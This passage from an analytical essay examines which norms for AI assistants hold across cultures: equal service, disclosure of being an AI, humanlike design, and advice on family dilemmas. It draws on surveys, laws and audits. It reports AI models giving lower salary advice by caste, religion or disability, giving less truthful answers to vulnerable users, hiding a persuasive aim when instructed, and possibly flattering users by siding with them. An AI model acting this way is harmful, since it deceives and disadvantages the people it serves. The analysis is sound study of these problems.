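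People in China, India and Israel gave about 26 percent to the more distant person, while Ethiopians gave 46 percent. Western countries did not stand out. Brazilians, Nigerians and Moroccans gave strangers more than Americans did, and Germany ranked next to Bangladesh. Richer countries were, if anything, slightly less generous to strangers. This ranking is evidence against the idea that concern for strangers spread from the West.

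Differences between countries accounted for only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals. Some of the rest is measurement error, but people within a country also differ from each other. Many people in India, for example, always split the money equally.

Cappelen and colleagues also found that women and younger people gave strangers about two percentage points more than men and older people did, in rich and poor countries alike. Graduates gave strangers more than other people did in rich Western countries, but less in poorer countries. Allowing for income, people gave strangers less in countries where cousin marriage is more common or where people's ancestors relied more on irrigation. One explanation is that people who depend on relatives and neighbors for their living learn to put them first, but these correlations cannot establish that.

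Experience of democracy also predicted more equal division, even among people of the same age and country of residence, but the estimated effect is small. A lifetime under the most democratic institutions rather than the least democratic would add about four percentage points to a stranger's share. About 11 percent of decisions gave more to the stranger than to the closer person, often because of confusion or recording errors, and the researchers reversed roughly half of these. Most of their findings hold without this correction, but the effect of democracy becomes statistically insignificant.

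### Treaties, reservations and opinions about women

The Universal Declaration gives its rights to everyone "without distinction of any kind", and names sex, religion, national origin and birth among the distinctions it rules out. Later treaties made this binding law, most relevantly the 1965 convention against racial discrimination and the 1979 convention against discrimination toward women. Nearly every country has joined both. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, can hardly have imposed this norm on the world, since it signed the women's convention in 1980 but has never ratified it.

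Many governments joined the women's convention with reservations, which are statements that they will not be bound by some part of a treaty. Saudi Arabia declared that it had no obligation to observe any term that contradicts Islamic law. India said it would apply certain articles on custom and marriage only in keeping with its policy of not interfering in a community's personal affairs without that community's consent. Several European governments objected to the broadest reservations because the convention forbids any that defeat its purpose.

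These reservations limit the agreement, but they mostly concern marriage, family law and the nationality of children. Few governments reserved a right to treat women worse in a clinic or give them worse information at a public office, and those services are closer to what an assistant does.

The convention on racial discrimination also has gaps. It covers discrimination based on "descent", and its monitoring committee interprets that term to include caste. India rejects this interpretation, although its own constitution bans caste discrimination. The convention also exempts distinctions that states draw between citizens and non-citizens. Nationality is therefore the weakest part of the norm in law, as it is in the survey of giving.

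Public opinion about women is more divided than the treaties suggest. The World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since 1981, asks whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Fewer than one in ten Americans and Swedes agree, but large majorities in Egypt and Pakistan do, so equal treatment of women in hiring would fail the endorsed test. Support for equality varies by issue even in Egypt, where far fewer people agree that university matters more for a boy than for a girl.

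The job question and the $1,000 question are both about scarce goods. A job given to a woman is not available to a man, and any money given to the stranger leaves less for the friend. An assistant's answers are not scarce in this way. A woman who gets a careful explanation of her lease takes nothing from her brother, so someone who thinks men should come first in a shortage has no obvious reason to want her explanation to be worse. These surveys therefore probably understate support for equal service from an assistant, except when it gives advice on competing with other people, such as what salary to demand.

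### Impartiality as a duty of office

The survey of giving also asked people what they would do with their own money. People who favor relatives at home may still expect a clerk who hands out public money to be impartial.

Confucius put a son's loyalty to his father above reporting the father's theft. Yet China's Qing dynasty barred officials from serving in their home provinces, largely because relatives and friends there would expect favors. The government assumed that officials would feel loyal to their families and tried to keep that loyalty from affecting their work.

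Modern professional codes have similar requirements. In 2001 senior judges, most of them from Asia and Africa, met in Bangalore and drafted principles of judicial conduct that include impartiality and equal treatment of everyone before the courts. Doctors pledged in the World Medical Association's 1948 Declaration of Geneva not to let religion, nationality, race, politics or social standing come between them and their patients. These codes are good evidence that impartiality in office is not a purely Western idea, but weaker evidence of what the public expects, because judges and doctors wrote them.

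Governments have been more cautious about officials in general. The UN Convention against Corruption, which nearly all states have joined, requires them to outlaw bribery but only to consider outlawing the wider abuse of office. An official who gives a contract to his cousin without taking a bribe may fall outside the binding part.

Some evidence suggests that private loyalties affect how people act in public roles. The Dutch researcher Fons Trompenaars asked business people in many countries to imagine riding in a car with a close friend who is speeding and hits a pedestrian. Nobody else saw the accident, and the friend will escape serious trouble if the passenger testifies that he was driving within the limit. More than nine in ten Swiss, Canadians and Americans said they would not help him, compared with fewer than half of South Koreans and Venezuelans.

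This counts against any claim that everyone puts public duty first. But the passenger is both a friend and a witness, and the story does not cover who should judge the case. A Venezuelan who would lie for the driver might still object if the judge were the pedestrian's uncle. Researchers could test whether people hold different roles to different standards by asking the same people how a relative, a witness, a judge and an assistant should each behave.

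The argument from role is stronger for an assistant than for a human official. A clerk who favors his brother breaks one duty to keep another, and many people will sympathize. An assistant has no family, and it fulfills no other duty by giving better advice to Jains than to Sikhs, so even someone who admires family loyalty has no reason to defend the favoritism.

### Do assistants treat users alike?

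The most detailed recent audit, *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), asked nine models for advice about money in India. Each prompt came from an imaginary technology worker or new graduate who wanted to know what salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge a customer. The researchers kept the person's qualifications the same and changed one detail, such as caste, religion, home region, gender, disability, or whether the person came from a city or a village. They wrote 39,150 prompts, half in English and half in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online.

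The gap for each pair of otherwise identical prompts is the difference between the two answers divided by their average. If a model estimates 900,000 rupees for one graduate and 1,100,000 for another, the gap is 20 percent. The mean gap across all nine models was 20.2 percent.

The table also shows how consistently each model ranked the groups from one prompt to the next. A consistency of 1 means the ranking was the same for every prompt, and 0 means the rankings had no pattern.

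| Model | Developer's country | Mean gap (%) | Consistency, English | Consistency, Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 8.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 11.8 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 12.0 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 13.5 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| GLM 5.1 | China | 18.5 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 19.0 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
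| GPT-5.4-mini | United States | 28.5 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 32.7 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 37.9 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The 20.2 percent figure can make differences in pay seem larger than they are. If a model suggests a raise of 10 percent to one engineer and 8 percent to another on the same salary, the gap counts as 22 percent, although their new salaries would differ by less than 2 percent. Raises produced the largest gaps for most of the models.

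Some of the gap is also instability, since models can change their answers when a user changes an unimportant word. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), which studied whether answers vary with the user's name, describes a request where the difference between the answers for two names disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some". To separate prejudice from instability, we would need to know how much the salary figures change when the added detail is irrelevant, such as a favorite color.

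The low consistency scores suggest that instability explains a lot, especially for DeepSeek and Sarvam, but not everything. Several models gave lower figures to people with an intellectual disability than to people with no disability, across several kinds of question. They also often recommended charging customers from big cities more than customers from villages. A village customer may be poorer, so a lower price could be considerate, but the disability gap is harder to excuse.

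The favored religion or gender depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored Jains and gave lower figures to Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 treated the main religions much the same. Kimi K2.5 gave its lowest figures to men. People in every group therefore have a selfish reason to support equal service, because none can count on being favored.

The results also complicate the export claim, because the only Indian model had the largest gaps. Training a model in India did not by itself produce equal treatment of Indians. But this model was also among the least consistent, so its larger gaps may reflect less stability rather than more prejudice.

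Giving every user the same salary figure is not always the most truthful answer. Nair and colleagues cite research showing that caste pay gaps in India persist among workers with the same education and experience, so an honest forecast of a Dalit engineer's salary offer might be lower than one for a Brahmin engineer. But a forecast is different from advice on what to ask for, and a low suggestion could lead her to accept less. An assistant can be both honest and fair by suggesting the same figure to both engineers and telling either of them about the pay gap if it is relevant.

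Users can get worse service without stating which group they belong to. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that three leading models of the time gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. Users also can't leave their dialect out of a question the way they can leave out their religion. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors made the problem worse.

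Giving everyone the same answer can also treat users unequally. If someone asks about unemployment insurance without naming a country, an assistant that always describes the American rules will help a user in Ohio but mislead one in Germany. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examines 2,520 answers to questions of this kind and treats an answer as cautious if it covers several countries or asks which one the user means. The language of the question is a poor guide to the user's country, since a person in Berlin may well write in English. Treating users equally therefore means giving them equally useful answers, and those answers sometimes have to differ.

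Unequal service is also hard for its victims to notice. The Dalit engineer sees only the raise the assistant suggested to her, so she cannot detect the bias. This is a strong reason to make equal service a fixed limit and to have outsiders audit it.

### Equal service without promoting equality

An assistant can serve everyone equally well without arguing for a more equal society. India reserves some university places and government jobs for members of disadvantaged castes. If a Brahmin and a Dalit each ask how the system works, equal service means answering both with the same accuracy and patience, even though only one of them may qualify. The assistant can do this without telling either of them that the system is just.

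OpenAI's 2025 rules make fairness a fixed limit but allow different positions on affirmative action. By default, the model describes the arguments on each side, but a business may deploy a version that opposes affirmative action. The model may also discuss differences between groups, such as average American test scores by ethnicity, as long as it doesn't treat individuals differently because of those differences.

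The survey of giving supports separating equal service from egalitarian politics. People who divided money more equally also tended to want their government to reduce inequality and admit more immigrants, but these links were much weaker outside rich Western countries. In much of the world, people's willingness to treat strangers equally is only weakly related to their politics. If an assistant combined equal service with Western egalitarian politics, many people would have a reason to reject both.

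Fairness toward people other than the user is more contested than equal service but less so than political advocacy. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* distinguishes fairness toward the user from fairness toward people the user is evaluating. For example, a landlord who wants a tenant of his own religion might ask an assistant to choose among applicants. OpenAI's rule forbids the model to discriminate when it helps users make decisions, so it applies here. The applicants are treated more fairly because the landlord gets worse service, at least by his own standards.

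Some legal systems let housing providers turn applicants away because of their religion. In 2005, for example, India's Supreme Court allowed a housing cooperative in Ahmedabad to limit its membership to Parsis, a small religious minority. A minority that fears disappearing may have a better reason to exclude outsiders than a landlord who dislikes Muslims, yet a rule that ignores religion treats both requests alike. A developer can defend such a rule as protection for applicants who never agreed to the assistant's involvement, but would find it harder to claim that people everywhere already accept it.

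## Saying that it is an AI

The applicants whom a landlord turns away may never learn that an AI took part in the decision. People can also talk to an AI directly without realizing it. Suppose a woman in Manila messages her bank late at night about a missing transfer. "Grace" answers at once, apologizes warmly and asks how her evening has been. If Grace is an AI, three different norms might apply:

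- **No denial.** If the customer sincerely asks whether Grace is a person, Grace must not say yes.
- **Disclosure.** Grace must tell her that it is an AI before she asks.
- **No human-like behavior.** Grace must not use a human name, make small talk or express sympathy as a person would.

An assistant can follow one of these norms and break another. If Grace begins by saying that it is an AI and then chats about the customer's evening, it has disclosed what it is but still behaves like a person.

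None of the 60 societies that Curry and colleagues studied had talking machines, so the attested test can't be applied directly. Older rules against impersonation, public opinion, and AI laws from different regions provide evidence that can partly replace it.

### Older rules against impostors

China's seventh-century Tang code made exile the punishment for falsely claiming to hold an official post. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 made "cheating by personation" a crime, and Pakistan and Malaysia have similar provisions. However, British officials wrote the Indian code, so those three countries count as one case of a rule that Britain exported.

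Such rules protect people who rely on a claim about who somebody is. The bank's customer might rely on Grace being human, for example by assuming that Grace can make an exception for her or that somebody will be in trouble if the money never turns up. Protecting her is a good reason to forbid Grace to deny being an AI. It is not a reason to forbid small talk, and it is a weaker reason to require disclosure, since rules against impostors do not oblige honest strangers to announce what they are.

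In Meta's 2023 forum, majorities in all four countries opposed using a chatbot to conduct a relationship with someone who does not know about it. However, more PRISM respondents wanted human-like behavior than rejected it.

### Laws in force in December 2026

Several governments now require disclosure. The table compares four of their laws.

| Place | In force since | Who must comply | What they must do | Main exceptions |
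|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2, 2026 | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, including foreign providers | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, by the first interaction at the latest | Cases where it is obvious; systems the law authorizes for fighting crime |
| China | July 15, 2026 | Providers of services that imitate a person and offer the public continuing emotional interaction | Tell users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person | Customer service, factual questions, work, education and research, if there is no continuing emotional interaction |
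| California | January 1, 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots available in the state | Give clear notice that the chatbot is not human | Cases where no reasonable person would be misled; customer service, business uses, some games and devices |
| Vietnam | March 1, 2026 | Suppliers of AI systems that interact directly with people, including foreign suppliers | Design and run the system so that users know they are dealing with it | Systems already in use have until March 2027, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance |

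The European duty is the broadest. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot meet it with a line in the terms and conditions or by calling the chatbot an "assistant". The Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to those where there is almost no doubt that the user is dealing with an AI. A coding tool sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot open to the general public, including children and people with disabilities, does not.

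China's rules are narrower but stricter. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they target companions and virtual relationships, and probably do not apply to providers outside China. The full text, translated into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires providers to remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems to be growing dependent, the provider must also display a prominent reminder that the replies come from an AI.

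California requires notice that a chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this standard. Operators must repeat the notice every three hours for users they know are minors. Utah's law is the closest in the United States to a ban on an AI denying that it is one. Since 2024, it has required businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose this when a consumer asks. It requires them to disclose it unprompted only in some professional services.

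In Vietnam, a law and a government decree now cover both foreign and local companies, but Baker McKenzie (2026) reports long grace periods for existing systems. A chatbot that was already answering Vietnamese customers in February 2026 might therefore still not disclose that it is an AI.

These laws differ on a bank's helpdesk, one of the places where people are most likely to meet an AI without choosing to. In Paris, Grace would have to disclose that it is an AI. In Shanghai and Los Angeles, the companion rules exclude ordinary customer service. An older Californian law, in force since 2019, would apply to Grace only if the bank used it to deceive people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. All four laws cover an AI companion that a user could mistake for a person.

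### Did these governments reach the same rule independently?

Vietnam may have copied its rule from Europe rather than arriving at it independently. IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls the law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", in which other countries adopt European rules. California more likely arrived at its rule independently, because it passed its older law in 2018, more than two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. China's rules came from a different worry, that AI companions would make people emotionally dependent.

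Copying weakens the evidence for the attested test, as borrowing between neighboring peoples does. Copying matters less for the agreed test, because a government that copies a rule has still adopted it, though it may have done so partly to make trade with Europe easier. Four jurisdictions on three continents fall far short of covering every region, and two of the four laws exempt much of what assistants do.

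### What an AI label changes

A disclosure helps only people who would otherwise have been mistaken. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw that label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions.

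On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group without a label and by 13.1 points in the group with one. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who also saw the aim and the instructions. The label probably made no difference because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, 98 or 99 percent said so afterward, and 29.5 percent of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

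The experiment suggests that "I am an AI" is often less useful than "I have been told to change your mind." The European Commission wants AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting, but even that may not be enough, because everyone in the experiment knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. The experiment does not show that labels are useless for people who mistake an AI for a person, such as a widower who thinks he has met someone online.

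### Norms among people and norms for machines

Developers who want an assistant to fit local manners can go wrong by starting from local etiquette, as Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cultural Compass*. The paper sorts social norms partly by who is interacting, and separates norms between people from norms between a person and an AI.

One example, from Singapore, is that people must address the eldest member of a household politely. An assistant needs to know this when a user asks how to greet her fiancé's grandmother, but it has no household in which to follow the rule itself. By contrast, a Canadian norm against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited could apply to an assistant as well as to a guest. An assistant can therefore fail by giving a user bad advice about other people's expectations or by treating the user badly itself.

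People may expect different behavior from an AI than from a person, even when the same norm could apply to both. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people relaxed the norm of reciprocity with AI, and suggest people may want an AI to be more deferential than a person. These expectations also vary between cultures.

Suppose that in Grace's city a polite clerk asks about a customer's family before getting down to business, and the customer asks about the clerk's family in return. Grace can ask about the customer's family. But if it answers the customer's question by describing two children of its own, it claims to be a person. By following manners meant for people, it would break the ban on denying that it is an AI.

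No society expects people to introduce themselves as human, because until recently nobody had reason to doubt it. So the lack of such a custom is also not evidence against requiring an AI to say that it is an AI.

Cheng and colleagues also tested three models from 2024 and 2025. When the user did not mention a country, Gemini 2 Flash broke norms for machines in 23 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 11 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 5 percent. But the researchers used another AI model to determine which norms applied and whether the answers broke them, and human experts did not check the results. The norms came from a collection about how people treat one another, because few collections cover machines. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about what users in any country expect of an AI, and researchers need to ask users directly.

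### A four-minute conversation in ten countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person chatted for about four minutes in a local language, on everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told everyone in advance that it was a chatbot, and instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human.

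Disclosure does not stop people from finding a chatbot humanlike. Almost 68 percent of participants still rated the chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75 percent rated it conscious to some degree. The consciousness rating may mean less than it seems to, because the researchers had asked about consciousness. When participants explained in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned it. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24 percent whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23 percent how fast it replied.

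On a scale from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike), the average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Because the lower group includes Japan and South Korea, the split matches national income at least as well as it matches a division between the West and everyone else. People in some countries may also tend to give higher ratings whatever the question.

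When asked about future systems, 76 percent of participants wanted AI that was more humanlike than the one they had just used, so a ban on humanlike behavior would probably fail the endorsed test. Participants may have been thinking more of better conversation than of imitation, since the qualities they noticed were flow and understanding. That would make a strict ban even less attractive, because it would remove much of what makes an assistant pleasant to use.

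### Making the chatbot more human

In a follow-up experiment with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues changed the chatbot's presentation and sociability. The versions with a more human presentation had a local first name, a human emoji, informal language and replies that arrived at varying speeds. The more sociable versions showed more warmth and empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. Each participant chatted with one of the four combinations and again knew that it was an AI.

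Across all six countries combined, the version that was more human in both respects scored 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness than the version that was less human in both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe this effect as reliable across countries, but when each country was analysed separately, the increase was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

Participants also sent more messages to the most human version, but they did not trust it more. The researchers measured trust with a game in which each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send some to the chatbot. The game tripled whatever they sent, and the chatbot decided how many points to give back. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human versions.

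Brazilians who used a chatbot with a human-like design were more inclined to use it again, saw it more as a friend and said they trusted it more. In Japan, a chatbot with the human presentation but without the added warmth had the opposite effect on all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest, though nobody has tested this, that Japanese users are quicker to notice when the imitation is false because they are more familiar with humanlike machines.

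The contrast between Brazil and Japan is interesting but not firm. Each version had about 100 participants per country, enough to detect only fairly large effects. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would look significant by chance. The finding about overall trust is much stronger, but it comes from short conversations about harmless subjects. It may not hold for someone who confides in a companion every night for a year.

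Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that rules should depend on culture and context instead of restricting human-like design everywhere. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth did the work while there. Their data support the case against a blanket ban but not a separate rule for each country, because a national average doesn't show which people in Brazil, for example, find a chatty chatbot irritating.

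### Judging companions from the outside

In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) found more agreement between countries. They had an AI model write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed one of 13 companion-like behaviors, such as describing its feelings, claiming to have a sister or calling the user "my darling". Then 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria each read and rated ten conversations.

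Whether or not the chatbots acted like companions, Indians and Nigerians trusted them more than Americans did, and Nigerians also found them more likable and humanlike. Companion-like behavior slightly lowered the ratings, and Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference in this effect between the four countries. Claiming a relationship with the user was among the behaviors that put readers off most consistently, and it even made the chatbot seem less human.

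The agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. The average effects were tiny, at 0.04 points for likability and 0.06 for humanlikeness on five-point scales, so differences between countries would be hard to detect. All the participants read English, and they were judging somebody else's conversation, where a term of endearment can embarrass a reader even if it comforts the person it was meant for.

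This study included neither Brazil nor Japan, so it does not contradict the contrast between them. Both studies found that baseline ratings varied between countries, but neither established how much of this variation comes from culture and how much from people's habits in using rating scales. A developer therefore cannot conclude from high ratings in Nigeria that Nigerians want a chatbot to claim a family.

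### Which of the three norms travels

The most widely acceptable rule here is that an AI must not deny being an AI. People in many societies object to deception, and whether users think they are talking to an AI affects how they understand everything else in the conversation. A disclosure law would achieve little if a chatbot could announce that it was an AI and later deny it. The European Commission says explicitly that an AI system must disclose what it is whenever someone asks.

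The word "sincerely" has to stay in the norm, because a user may want the assistant to play a human detective who insists that he is human. Sometimes it is unclear whether a question is sincere. A woman who has talked for months to an invented boyfriend on a companion app might type "Are you real?" as part of the story, or because she has started to wonder. The assistant should step out of the role and tell her. This would spoil one scene if she was still playing, but staying in the role could leave her planning a life around someone who does not exist.

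The hardest objection is that telling the truth can be unkind. An old man with dementia may mistake his companion robot's voice for his late wife's and ask whether it is her. The truth could make him grieve again each time he hears it, and many loving relatives would lie. An assistant can often comfort him by asking about her, without claiming to be her or forcing the subject, but some families will reasonably want more than that. Still, the European guidelines treat old people as needing extra protection from confusion about AI, so they offer little support for a general exception.

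A fixed rule can therefore forbid businesses to tell a public assistant to deny that it is an AI, while leaving users free to set up a fiction in which it does. The rule does not suit every AI system, since the European exception for fighting crime covers undercover AI agents, which would be useless if they had to admit they were AI.

A duty to disclose is widely acceptable if it applies only when people might otherwise be misled. The four laws differ over which services to cover and how obvious an AI has to be before the duty lapses, but none contains a justification for letting users of a companion service believe they are talking to a person. A developer can avoid most of these differences by having every assistant identify itself as an AI once, at the start. Repeating the disclosure has a drawback, since Americans in an earlier study by Anthis and colleagues found chatbots less likable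 when they mentioned being an AI wherever it was relevant. Reminders are easier to justify for children and for users who show signs of dependence.

The ban on human-like behavior lacks universal acceptance. Most people in the ten-country study wanted more human-like behavior, and China's government encourages companion services for the elderly. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the same rules forbid providers to foster emotional dependency or damage users' real relationships. They also ban virtual partners for minors. Those limits concern what a provider does with a user's affection, and even a plain-spoken chatbot could violate some of them. For adults, warmth is better left as a default that each user can change, so that people in any country can choose a friend or a search tool.

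## Advice about family, marriage and work

People ask assistants for advice whether they treat them as friends or search tools. Suppose Ngozi, a pharmacist in Lagos and the eldest of four children, has a job offer from a hospital in Toronto. Her aging parents want her to stay. She explains this to an assistant and asks, "What should I do?"

An assistant takes a side in an old argument whether it tells Ngozi to follow her ambitions or to stay. Researchers can therefore test the export claim by comparing what assistants tell people like her with what people in her country believe.

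### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) presents ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, which closely resembles Ngozi's, an eldest child has a career opportunity in another country, but the parents are struggling and the extended family says the eldest has a duty to stay. Others involve a wife whose husband expects her to give up her career, a proposed marriage without affection, and a manager making a costly mistake.

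Jeripity Venkata asked each question in plain English for the United States and in three versions for each of the nine other countries: in a local language, in that language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with the same sentence. The three assistants gave 840 answers in all.

Two other AI models rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist, putting the person's own wishes first). Jeripity Venkata then converted national averages from the World Values Survey to the same scale and subtracted them from the ratings. Nigeria's survey score for the eldest child's dilemma was 1.61, so an answer rated 4 would count as 2.39 points too individualist for Nigeria.

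The average gap was 0.76 points. It was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Jeripity Venkata emphasizes the gaps for Nigeria (1.85) and India (0.82), the two countries with the most collectivist survey scores. The table shows the average gap for each of the ten countries, calculated from the paper's ratings and survey scores.

| Country | Average rating of the advice | Average survey score | Gap |
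|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

Russia, China and Brazil have larger gaps than India. Indians received the least individualist advice, close to the middle of the scale. The advice varied little across the other nine countries, so most of the differences in the last column come from the survey scores.

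The American row fits poorly with the claim that assistants export American values. If they simply passed on those values, their advice to Americans should match American opinion, but that advice was also more individualist than the survey score.

The gap was widest for the wife's career (1.85), the arranged marriage (about 1.8) and an unhappy marriage with young children (1.44). It was slightly negative (−0.26) for the employee who wanted to challenge a manager, so the assistants seemed more deferential than the public at work.

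### What the survey questions really asked

These gaps are only as reliable as the survey scores, which have a serious flaw. Jeripity Venkata gives the number of the survey question behind each comparison, but in the World Values Survey's questionnaire, four of the five numbers belong to questions about something else.

For the eldest child's dilemma, the audit measures obedience with question 31, which asks whether men make better business executives than women. The question it labels "authority" is about confidence in the government, the one labeled "gender" is about confidence in universities, and the one labeled "divorce" asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Only the question about the importance of religion matches its label.

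The scores suggest that Jeripity Venkata used the wrong data, rather than using the right data and copying the wrong numbers. On "authority", China gets the most collectivist score possible and Mexico the most individualist, which makes more sense as a ranking of trust in government. On "divorce", Japan gets the most individualist score possible. This fits the real question well, because World Values Survey's *9 Distinctive Trends in Japan* (2021) reports that Japanese respondents tend to dislike authority.

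Both reversals therefore look doubtful. Jeripity Venkata thinks the assistants relied on an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. But Japan's survey score is high largely because its people care little for religion and dislike authority, and neither has much bearing on whether a daughter should move to Toronto. The reversal persists without the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, though that calculation still includes the religion scores.

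The workplace result compares advice about a manager with trust in government. In the dilemma, objecting openly could also damage the user's career, so the assistants may just have been prudent. Jeripity Venkata instead suggests that they absorbed the tone of human resources guides.

The average gap of 0.76 is also hard to interpret. Several countries have survey scores of exactly 1 or 5, which a national average can reach only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. The calculation probably stretched the scores so that the most extreme countries fell at the ends of the scale. A survey score of 3 therefore may not mean the same thing as an advice rating of 3, and 0.76 is not a reliable measure of the distance between survey answers and the advice.

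### What remains of the audit

The ratings of the advice do not depend on the survey. One of the two judges, DeepSeek-V3, also rated how much each answer stressed personal autonomy and how much it stressed family. Out of 5, the averages were about 4.6 for autonomy and 2.8 for family.

The judges knew each user's country, which could have influenced their ratings. But the plain English question was identical for Nigeria and the United States, and the average ratings were almost the same, at 4.17 and 4.23. A bigger worry is that AI judges may share the assistants' idea of balanced advice. Human raters from each country would be a better check.

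The word "individualist" is also too broad. In one dilemma, a family tries to stop a user with severe anxiety from seeing a therapist, and an assistant might recommend therapy for the sake of the user's health. In another, the user learns that a relative is harming people outside the family, and an assistant might recommend reporting the relative to protect his victims. A judge could easily score both answers as individualist because both go against the family.

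In some of the dilemmas, users also say what they want, as when the wife says, "I do not want to give up my career." An assistant that always sided with the user would look individualist in every country. Researchers could test for this by having the husband or the parents ask for advice instead. If the assistant told Ngozi's father to insist that she stay, it would be flattering its users rather than promoting individualism.

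The audit is thus fair evidence that three assistants emphasized personal choice almost everywhere, but it doesn't reliably show how far they departed from local opinion. Their advice also varied with where users said they were from. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average rating from 4.17 to about 3.8, and the average was only 3.05 for English questions from users who said they were Indian.

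### Is public opinion the right standard for advice?

Question 38 of the World Values Survey fits Ngozi's case because it asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. In China, 98 percent of respondents agreed, 62 percent of them strongly, according to the IHSN survey catalog's *World Values Survey* (2023). In Taiwan, 75 percent agreed, but only 21 percent agreed strongly, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024). Within Europe, agreement ranges from 93 percent in Georgia to 16 percent in the Netherlands, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post-Christian Europe*. *Family policy from a global perspective* finds strong agreement in all the African countries surveyed and relatively high disagreement in Japan, Germany and the United States.

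People clearly disagree about the duty to care for parents, but part of the disagreement may come from different circumstances. *Family policy from a global perspective* suggests that Japanese people feel less obliged to care for their parents partly because public services increasingly provide that care. A Dutch daughter and a Nigerian daughter might love their parents equally, but only the Dutch one can count on a visiting nurse. This supports the objection to descriptive relativism that societies can share the same values but apply them under different conditions.

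Even a well-chosen survey question would not settle what to tell Ngozi. She can accept that she has a duty to her parents and still wonder whether sending money from Toronto would fulfill it. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They found that participants' answers to general questionnaires only weakly predicted what they put first in concrete situations.

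Ngozi may also differ from the average Nigerian, since someone who never considered leaving would have no reason to ask. Average opinion may be a bad guide even for a typical user. If most people in a country thought wives should give up their jobs when their husbands ask, an assistant that matched public opinion would tell a wife whose husband asked to resign, and we would not normally call that good advice just because it was popular.

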